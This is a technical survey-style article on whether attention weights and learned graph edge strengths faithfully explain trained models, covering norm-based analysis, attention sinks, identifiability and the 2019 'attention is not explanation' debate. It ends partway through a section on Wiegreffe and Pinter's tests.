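# Attention Weights, Learned Edges and Stable Dependency Paths as Explanations of Trained Models

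## Attention weights, learned edges and the claims made from them

Attention weights and learned edge strengths are numbers inside trained neural networks that govern how much information passes from one part of the input to another. Attention weights occur in transformers, the network design behind today's large language models. Learned edge strengths occur in graph networks, which work on linked items such as the atoms of a molecule or the speed sensors along a motorway. Both give a table with one number for each pair of items, and researchers in many fields interpret such tables as showing which items depend on which.

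A reader might infer from a large number in the table that the trained model relies on a link, that two quantities are dependent in the data, or that one of them acts on the other in the world. These claims require different evidence, and one can be true while another is false, even in a system with only three variables.

### How an attention layer works

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates every vector by mixing in information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave the mechanism its standard form.

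For each position the layer computes three new vectors, using three matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The query and the key serve only for matching. To update position *i*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position *j* (multiply entry by entry, then add), which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into shares: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the shares are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares:

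$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

For all positions at once, the same calculation reads

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in each query and key vector. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from.

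The attention weight $w_{ij}$ is the share that position *i* gives to position *j*. Suppose three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2.

The layer computes new weights for every input. It has several attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel, and each head has its own matrices and so its own weights. The original transformer's encoder, the half that reads the input, had six layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 tables of weights for a single sentence. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to each position's previous vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. An attention weight is therefore part of one step in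 a much longer calculation.

### How a graph network passes messages

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing graph models follow one scheme. In each round, a node *v* collects a message from every neighbour *w* and then updates its own vector *h*:

$$m_v=\sum_{w\in N(v)}M(h_v,h_w,e_{vw}),\qquad h_v^{\text{new}}=U(h_v,m_v)$$

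*N(v)* is the set of neighbours, $e_{vw}$ describes the edge (for a molecule, the type of bond), and *M* and *U* are learned functions. After the last round, a readout function combines the node vectors into a prediction. One round carries information across one edge, so after three rounds a node's vector can reflect nodes three edges away. A dependency path is a chain of links along which a change in an input reaches an output.

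Chemists know which atoms share a bond, so they can give a network the graph of a molecule. In many other settings the graph is unknown and the network has to supply one, for example through attention. Joshi (2025) points out in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that an attention layer is message passing on a graph in which every token neighbours every other token. The message from *j* to *i* is the value vector of *j* multiplied by the attention weight. Graph attention networks use nearly the same formula but restrict it to the neighbours in a given graph.

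The alternative is to store the edges as part of the model. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, did this for traffic forecasting. Their network holds two short vectors for each road sensor, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target, and fills both with random numbers at the start. Stacked up, the vectors form two matrices, $E_1$ and $E_2$, from which the network computes an adjacency matrix, a table with one edge strength for each pair of sensors:

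$$\tilde{A}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(E_1E_2^{\top}\right)\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $E_1$ and $E_2$ along with the network's other parameters, solely to reduce the average forecast error. After training, the matrix is fixed, so it is the same for a quiet Sunday as for a Monday rush hour, whereas attention weights change with every input.

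Two details of the formula matter when reading the matrix as a map of connections. The softmax comes after the ReLU and turns a score of zero into a small positive share, so no edge vanishes completely, although Wu and colleagues describe the ReLU as eliminating weak connections. The edges also cannot vary independently. The Los Angeles data they used come from 207 sensors, so the matrix has 42,849 entries, and with vectors of length 10 the network computes all of them from 4,140 learned numbers.

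### Why people read these numbers as explanations

Attention weights are appealing partly because they add up to 1, and so look like percentages of credit. They also take no extra work to obtain, and the network actually multiplies by them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that attention produces an explicit map from token to token, unlike the opaque internal states of earlier recurrent networks. For tabular data, the map also has a constant shape, because the number of columns is fixed. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, note that the attention map can therefore be read as a stand-in for the adjacency matrix of a graph of features.

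People treat attention weights as explanations because, as *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) puts it, the weight represents the importance of the information from a source, and a weight of zero means that this information is irrelevant to the prediction. The claim about zero is nearly right, since nothing from that source enters that weighted average, although the same information may still arrive through another head or layer. But a softmax yields an exact zero only where the designer has masked a position, for instance to stop a language model from using later words. In practice, people infer large importance from a large weight, which the formula alone does not justify. Researchers have disputed this inference since 2019.

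Machine translation is the classic example from language. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a network that gives each English word a weight whenever it produces a French one. The network translated "European Economic Area" into French in reverse word order, beginning with "zone". The plotted weights link "zone" to "Area", then move back through the English phrase one word at a time. A reader who knows both languages can see that this alignment is correct, and the researchers took the weights to show which source words the model had treated as more important.

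Wu and colleagues offer a comparable case for time series. In their learned matrix for Los Angeles, the column for sensor 9 contains many high values and the column for sensor 47 few. They concluded that sensor 9 is influential for most of the network and found support on a map, where sensor 9 lies near the intersection of several main roads and sensor 47 on a single road. Recent papers still read the matrix this way. *Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* (2025) describes the matrix as letting the model "infer hidden dependencies", and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) credits learned matrices of this type with finding dependencies that the road map omits.

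### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Sensor 9 is influential" can mean that the trained model's forecasts for other roads would change if the input from sensor 9 changed. Testing this requires intervening on the model, usually by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input or the model and measuring what changes. Kadem and Zheng describe two versions for attention heads. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over the data set, so that the rest of the network is less likely to receive values that never occur in normal operation. They call the result causal evidence, which is correct for the network's computation, but the test doesn't show whether traffic at sensor 9 affects traffic on other roads.

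The statement can also be a claim about the data, that the speeds at sensor 9 contain information about later speeds elsewhere. Testing this requires a statistical method and the recorded speeds, preferably ones not used to fit the model, but not the trained network. It matters whether sensor 9 still adds information once the other sensors' speeds are known. In the graphs that Dubbeldam and colleagues use as their standard, a missing edge means that two variables are independent given all the others, and they warn that an edge in a causal graph means something else. To learn whether a method finds such edges in general, researchers try it on a graph whose true links they know because they simulated the data or established the links independently.

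Finally, the statement can be a claim about the road, that a jam at sensor 9 slows traffic elsewhere. The best evidence for this is an experiment, such as closing a lane near sensor 9 on randomly chosen days. Without one, the claim depends on assumptions, above all that nothing unrecorded affects traffic in both places. For example, commuters who leave home at seven could fill the junction at half past and the outlying roads a quarter of an hour later. A jam at sensor 9 would then predict later jams that it did not cause. The term "Granger causality", common in time-series work, makes this distinction easy to miss. Despite its name, it describes a relationship in the data, in which the past of one series improves the forecast of another.

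A model's use of a link does not establish that the dependency exists in the data, and a dependency in the data does not establish that the model uses it. As Dubbeldam and colleagues stress, the usual training objective measures only prediction error, so training does not reward recovering the correct graph. A model may rely on a coincidence in its training sample, or may not use a real dependency because another input already carries the same information.

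### A chain of three variables

Let *A* be random with mean 0 and variance 1, and let it drive *B*, which in turn drives *C*:

$$B=A+\text{noise},\qquad C=B+\text{noise}$$

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of *A*, and each is normally distributed with variance 1. The table gives the correlation of each pair, the correlation that remains when the third variable is held fixed, and the average effect of an outside intervention.

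| Pair | Correlation | With the third variable held fixed | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | 0.71 | 0.50 | Raising *A* by 1 raises *B* by 1; changing *B* leaves *A* alone |
| *B* and *C* | 0.82 | 0.71 | Raising *B* by 1 raises *C* by 1; changing *C* leaves *B* alone |
| *A* and *C* | 0.58 | 0 | Raising *A* by 1 raises *C* by 1, unless something holds *B* in place |

*C* depends on *A*, but not once *B* is known. This is mediated dependence, which runs only through the variables in between. The dependence of *C* on *B* is direct, because it remains when *A* is held fixed. The chain contains no interaction in the strict sense, a joint effect in which the influence of one input depends on the value of another, because its equations only add. (Many papers on learned graphs use "interaction" loosely for any link.)

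A well-trained model that predicts *C* from *A* and *B* ignores *A*, even though *A* is a cause of *C*, because the best forecast is *B*. If the data omit *B*, the best forecast is *A*, and the model uses an indirect link. If the measurement of *B* has noise of variance 1, the best forecast is half of *A* plus half of the measurement. The process is the same in all three cases, but in a faithful account of the model, *A* should get no credit in the first case, full credit in the second and half in the third.

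The data also do not determine the direction of the arrows. A reversed chain, in which *C* drives *B* with strength 2/3 and *B* drives *A* with strength 1/2, produces the same joint distribution if the noise terms have the right variances. Passively observing these three variables therefore cannot distinguish the two chains, however much data is collected. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing *A* and checking whether *C* changes.

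### Faithful, plausible and stable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the trained model uses, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Kadem and Zheng emphasise that the two properties are independent. For example, an engineer who knows the process would find "the forecast comes from *B*" plausible, but it would be false of the model that never received *B* and therefore predicts *C* from *A*. The alignment of "zone" with "Area" is clearly plausible, but that doesn't show whether the translation would change if the weights did.

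Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the sample, the training run or the setting changes. It helps to rule out accidents, because a link that appears in one training run and vanishes in the next is poor evidence. But a stable link in a model does not establish a direct link between the variables themselves. For example, a model trained without *B* would link *A* to *C* every time it was retrained, even though *A* has no direct link to *C*.

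A regime is a period or setting in which the process that generates the data stays the same. Suppose an outside controller takes over *B*, so that *B* no longer responds to *A*, while *C* still equals *B* plus noise. The equation for *C* is the same in both regimes, a property called invariance, so a model that forecasts *C* from *B* still works. But *A* now carries no information about *C*, so a model that forecasts *C* from *A* fails, however stable its weights were before the change.

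## What one attention weight measures

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and only the product enters the output. Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the larger weight contributes much less. Learned edge strengths in a graph network have the same limitation, because they multiply messages that vary in size.

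### Weight times value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a method. Once a head has averaged its value vectors, it multiplies the result by an output matrix. These steps only multiply and add, so the head's output at position *i* splits exactly into one vector per token:

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

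Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce its value vector, and $W^O$ is the output matrix. Norm-based analysis measures the length of each weighted vector, $\lVert w_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight $w_{ij}$ alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in hidden words, and ran the analysis on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of *f(x)* varied a good deal. Its standard deviation was 22% of its mean in the average head, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

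BERT's input format places a marker called the separator token after each paragraph. Kevin Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that this token receives remarkably large attention weights, although changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on the separator and the length of its vector, so where the weight is large, the vector tends to be short and their product stays small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

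BERT also discounts common words, but the attention weights don't show this. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas a word's rarity has almost no relation to its weight (0.06).

The same researchers returned to word alignment, where attention had looked so convincing in Bahdanau's translations. They trained a German-to-English transformer and compared its attention alignments with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for the weights and 25.0% for the norms, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a conventional word aligner. The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between weights and norms. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5% for the weights and 60.4% for the norms. The best layer's low error rates also depended on matching each row of weights to the English word the network had just read. When they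 matched the rows to the word it was about to write, the error rate rose to 47.7% for the weights and 41.4% for the norms. Even the lowest error rate shows only that the links are plausible.

Length is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out direction. Two contributions of length 5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, but a norm-based table would still show large values for both tokens.

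### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives large weights whether or not its content matters. In language models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks occur across such models, even small ones, and form during training once the model has learned effectively from enough data. They persist even when the input is a string of random tokens, so the meaning of the first word cannot explain them.

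According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks is that the softmax forces every row of weights to add up to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how the spare weight goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and so adds almost nothing to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* supports this explanation with an experiment that replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each position a number between 0 and 1 without fixing the total. No sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters.

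How a network builds its sink is less settled. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the weight on the first token is low until around the second layer, where it jumps. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the length of that token's internal vector jumps at the same layer, and infers that the long vector triggers the sink. (A long internal vector can still yield a short value vector, because the value matrix may shrink it.) The timing is suggestive, but both jumps could have a common cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) uses ablation to identify the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Each of these components is absent from some other models that still have sinks, so the paper concludes that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

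Deleting the column for the first token does not remove every sink from an attention map. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found other sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and draw less weight than the first token, though still a significant amount. Some sinks may also be useful. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that serve as a shared channel between positions, and notes that the two can look alike on a map. An analyst therefore has to measure the value vectors before dismissing a sink as empty.

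A gate gives the head another way to contribute nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of the attention step by numbers that the network computes from the current token, many of them close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens showed no attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims that ordinary softmax attention needs sinks for what it calls trigger-conditional tasks. The two results are compatible because the gate changes the architecture. Attention weights in a gated model still don't measure contributions. A weight of 0.9 may belong to a head whose output the gate has reduced almost to zero, so a norm-based analysis must also include the gate.

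### Different weights, same output

If two tokens have identical value vectors, swapping their attention weights does not change the output. For three tokens with values of 10, 10 and 30, the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give an output of 16, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. It is therefore impossible to tell from the output alone which of the first two tokens received more attention.

Different attention weights can produce the same output even when the tokens have different values. For example, if three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 0.15. The weights 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01 also give 0.15, although the second token's weight is more than twice as large.

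*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) derives the general condition under which different attention weights give the same output. The head's output is *AT*, where *A* is the matrix of weights and the rows of *T* are the vectors $f(x_j)$ of all *n* tokens. Every row of *T* comes from a value vector with only $d_v$ components (the head dimension), so at most $d_v$ rows can be linearly independent. If *n* > $d_v$, some nonzero vectors *a* satisfy *aT* = 0. Adding such a vector to a row of *A* changes the weights but not the output.

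The new weights must still be positive and add up to 1. The fixed total uses up one degree of freedom, so alternatives are certain to exist when

$$n>d_v+1$$

Softmax weights are all positive and stay positive if the change is small enough, although a weight very close to zero limits how large the change can be. BERT's head dimension is 64, so for an input of 512 tokens, each row of weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

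Brunner and colleagues proposed to strip out the part of the weights that has no effect. They call the remainder effective attention:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}\,A$$

The left null space LN(*T*) is the set of all vectors *a* with *aT* = 0. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, the effective weights are 0, 0.03 and 0.06. They reproduce the output of 0.15, and the first token's weight falls from 0.9 to 0, as it should for a token whose value is zero. But effective weights are no longer shares, because they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

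Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT the correlation between raw and effective attention falls as the input grows longer. In effective attention, the large weights on the separator token in the middle layers vanished, and so did a peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This agrees with the norm-based results, but the two methods can differ because effective attention removes only weights that have no effect, not those with a small effect. On inputs shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention in BERT was identical to raw attention. In the opening example, with value vectors of length 0.1 and 5, it would leave the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 unchanged unless the two vectors lay on one line.

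One objection to this analysis is that a network computes its weights from queries and keys, which give a single table for a given input, rather than working backwards from its output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues left this step out, and finds that whether the weights are unique also depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Short keys and queries limit the tables that a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternatives.

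### A defence through "efficient" attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, accept that non-uniqueness is a problem for explanation and try to fix it. On their account, a faithful explanation has to support the counterfactual that different attention would have led to a different prediction. This counterfactual is false for the raw weights if many tables of weights lead to the same output. They therefore remove only the parts of the weights that affect neither the output nor the sum of each row. Any two tables that give the same output then reduce to the same "efficient" table, whose rows still add up to 1.

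They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which would make them proper shares and, in their view, easier for people to interpret than Brunner's version. The proof fails, since in the example with values 0, 1 and 2 the efficient weights are about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Keeping the total at 1 also brings back the misleading credit that effective attention removes, because the first token still gets the largest weight even though its value is zero and it contributes nothing.

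Naim and Asher ran experiments on four collections of texts, including film reviews and news articles, using small networks with a single attention layer. Swapping the raw weights for the efficient ones shifted the predictions by only 0.002 to 0.005 on average, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift had to be small, because both tables give the same output by construction. The researchers then replaced each weight w with 1 − w and computed the efficient version of the result, which shifted the predictions by 0.06 to 0.18. So the predictions do respond to attention in these networks. But this replacement is drastic, because without rescaling the new weights add up to far more than 1 in any text of ordinary length. That leaves the more modest claim that the part of the attention table that determines the layer's output is unique and can be computed.

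### Matching brackets without a visible stack

Brunner's result concerns one network and the other weights that would have worked equally well in it. Networks trained separately on the same task can also end up with very different attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this with strings of brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. A Dyck language consists of strings in which brackets of several types match correctly, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. In the bounded version, brackets may nest only up to a fixed depth.

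The textbook way to process such a string is with a stack. A program puts each opening bracket on top of a pile and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top of the pile always determines which closing bracket may come next. One might therefore expect an attention head to give most of its weight to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had observed heads that did this.

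Wen and colleagues proved that the task does not require it. A matched pair does not affect what may follow, so in a network that predicts perfectly at any length, the contributions of the two brackets must cancel. They call this the balance condition and derive it for two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The condition constrains products of weight and value, and many attention patterns satisfy it. Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, is enough to generate the language at any length. The values of matched brackets then cancel in the average, and a feed-forward network reads the unmatched brackets from what is left. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy exceeded 99%.

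Ordinary training did not favour the stack pattern either. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points and compared their attention on the same 16 brackets by summing the squared differences between two networks' attention tables. The average difference was 2.20 for networks that received position information and 2.27 for those that did not, compared with 2.85 for purely random tables. Every trained network still predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time.

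The variation can be reduced. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, though changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded depth still produced quite different patterns. Most of the freely trained networks also had not learned a fully general method, since their accuracy fell on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Adding a training term that pushed the networks towards balance improved their accuracy on these longer strings.

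These results undermine inferences about the structure of the task from one trained network's attention pattern. A network can solve the task without a stack-like pattern, so the absence of one does not show that the network has failed to keep track of the brackets. Each of the 40 tables may still describe its own network accurately.

### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, but a token can count against a prediction. In a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", the two phrases push a sentiment classifier in opposite directions, but the weights for both are positive.

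Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat{y}}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If a token's score is positive, removing the token should lower the model's confidence, so Δ*C* should be positive too. The test counts a violation when the score and Δ*C* have opposite signs. For raw attention, a violation means that the token with the largest weight lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Because a model may react oddly to a damaged input, the researchers averaged over three forms of removal: deleting the token, setting its attention weight to zero and replacing it with a blank.

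They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks. The table gives the average violation rates for some of these methods. The "simpler networks" have one attention mechanism on top of another kind of network, and the transformers answered questions about images.

| Method | Simpler networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 0.244 | 0.423 |
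| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

The gradient in the last row is the rate at which the prediction changes with the attention weight, and it can be negative. In transformers, raw attention did barely better than random scores on this test. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector, as in norm-based analysis, helped little, as one would expect, since the product is also never negative.

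In the same transformers, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of each token's effect, compared with 0 for random scores. The weights therefore carried some information about how much a token matters, but almost none about whether the top token helps or hurts.

Liu and colleagues attribute the violations largely to raw attention's lack of a sign, which means it cannot show that a token counts against the answer. To check this, they split the gradient into its sign and its absolute size. On Yelp, a set of customer reviews, the violation rate was 0.31 for raw attention and 0.02 for attention times gradient. Keeping only the gradient's sign gave 0.16, which supports their explanation. But keeping only its size gave 0.15, and on a set of news articles the size alone did much better (0.07) than the sign alone (0.18). A good part of the improvement must therefore come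 from choosing a different top token, one that does support the answer.

### Attention, gradients and deletion in one model

In a sufficiently simple network it is possible to write down exactly what the weights omit. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this for a text classifier with one attention layer followed by one linear layer. With a single head, its score for a text is

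$$f=u\,o,\qquad o=\sum_t w_t v_t$$

where $w_t$ and $v_t$ are the weight and value vector of token *t*, and *u* is the row of numbers in the final layer. A positive score means a positive review. An attention-based explanation reports $w_t$ and leaves out both $v_t$ and *u*.

A gradient-based explanation starts from the rate at which the score changes when the token's input vector $e_t$ changes a little. Let $W_v$ and $W_k$ be the matrices that turn $e_t$ into its value and key, *q* the query, and *d* the number of components in the query. The gradient is then

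$$\nabla_{e_t}f=w_t\,W_v^{\top}u^{\top}+\frac{w_t}{\sqrt{d}}\;u\,(v_t-o)\;W_k^{\top}q$$

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value while its weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing the weight itself, and it is zero when the token's value equals the average *o*, because adding weight to such a token doesn't change the average. Both terms contain the factor $w_t$, which is why attention weights and gradients often correlate to some extent. They can still disagree about the sign, which depends on the other factors.

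LIME, a widely used method of explanation, treats the model as a black box. It replaces random words in the text with a placeholder many times, records the scores and fits a linear formula to them, with one coefficient per word. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues proved that the coefficient of the word at position *t* is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,\left(w_t\,u v_t-w'_t\,u v'_t\right)$$

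where $w'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value that the position would have in a text made up entirely of placeholders. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.4, $uv_t$ is −2 and the placeholder term is negligible. The word then lowers the score by 0.8, and LIME gives it a coefficient of −1.2, while the attention map shows only the positive 0.4. If $uv_t$ is zero, the final layer discards whatever the word passes on, and its weight is irrelevant however large it is.

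The formula also shows that LIME's result depends on which placeholder the analyst chooses, which is a weakness of the method. A word's coefficient is close to zero whenever the placeholder would have contributed about the same as the word.

The methods also give different results on real sentences. Lopardo and colleagues compared seven explanations of the same prediction for one film review. All seven gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked it as negative. The two explanations based on attention, the average and the maximum over the heads, ranked "popular" as the most important word, and none of the other five did.

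The formulas hold for a network with one layer and no nonlinear step after attention. In a deeper transformer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions when it reaches the second layer, so an attention weight there does not correspond to a single input word.

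## The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began in 2019 with text classifiers much simpler than a transformer. Most were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Each text therefore has only one row of weights, which people often displayed as a heat map over the words. As in a transformer's later layers, each hidden state can mix information from several words, so its weight does not apply to one word alone.

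### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights are faithful, one might expect them to rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on tasks that included classifying film reviews and hospital records and answering questions about news articles. They compared the attention weights with the gradient for each word's input, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and with the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the prediction when the word is removed.

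They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between the two classes.

| Data | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no context |
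|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The "no context" network processes each word separately before the attention layer, so its hidden states contain no information about neighbouring words. Its weights match the gradients much more closely, which suggests that the mixing inside the BiLSTM causes a large part of the mismatch.

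Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, and these could lower τ even if attention ranked the important words correctly. Jain and Wallace replied that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet on average, those two measures agreed better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2. They conceded that attention might still match the other measures for the top few words. They also didn't claim that gradients or leave-one-out scores were the ground truth, so the experiment shows that the measures disagree but not which one is wrong.

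### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste", and the network's predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006. In many other texts, too, the output hardly changed even though one weight had been dominant.

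They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. The search often found weights whose divergence was close to this maximum. For the film review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a probability of 0.01.

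Predictions from the records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a great deal, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words are such reliable signs of diabetes that the network has to attend to them. So in their experiments, predictions sometimes did depend on which words received the most weight, as readers of a heat map would assume.

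### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that enter the attention layer, not the words themselves. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Some networks attended to whole sentences and others to all the words at once.

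After training, the researchers set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Erasing the largest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in the recurrent networks that attended to sentences, 84% to 90% of the test texts kept the same predicted class under either erasure, even though these networks typically attend to ten sentences or fewer.

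Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights one at a time, starting with the largest, until the decision flipped. They compared this order with a random order and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order often flipped the decision with fewer erasures than the random order, but it did much worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models whose hidden states contained context, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for over half of the test texts. In all 16, it was the better of the two at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order was.

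For several combinations of network and dataset, the median text kept its predicted class until all or nearly all of the attention weights were erased. By itself, this is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. If six sentences of a question mention sport and any one of them is enough for the label "Sports", all six have to be erased to change the label, even with a perfect ranking. The comparison with the gradient order is stronger evidence, because it shows that erasing a smaller set of weights was enough to change the prediction and that ranking by attention did not identify such a set.

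Context again made a large difference. Decisions flipped much sooner in networks whose hidden states included only nearby words, and sooner still in networks without any context. Without context, attention was about as good as the gradient or better. On the Amazon reviews, even with the worst order, only 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their words erased before the decision flipped. But the networks without context were less accurate. Among networks that attended to all words at once, removing the recurrent layer lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon.

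### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so no trained network had produced them. The search also had a lot of freedom, since a two-class prediction is a single number and the average IMDB review has 179 words whose weights can vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the whole network into account and ran them on BiLSTMs with the same data. They scored the networks by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

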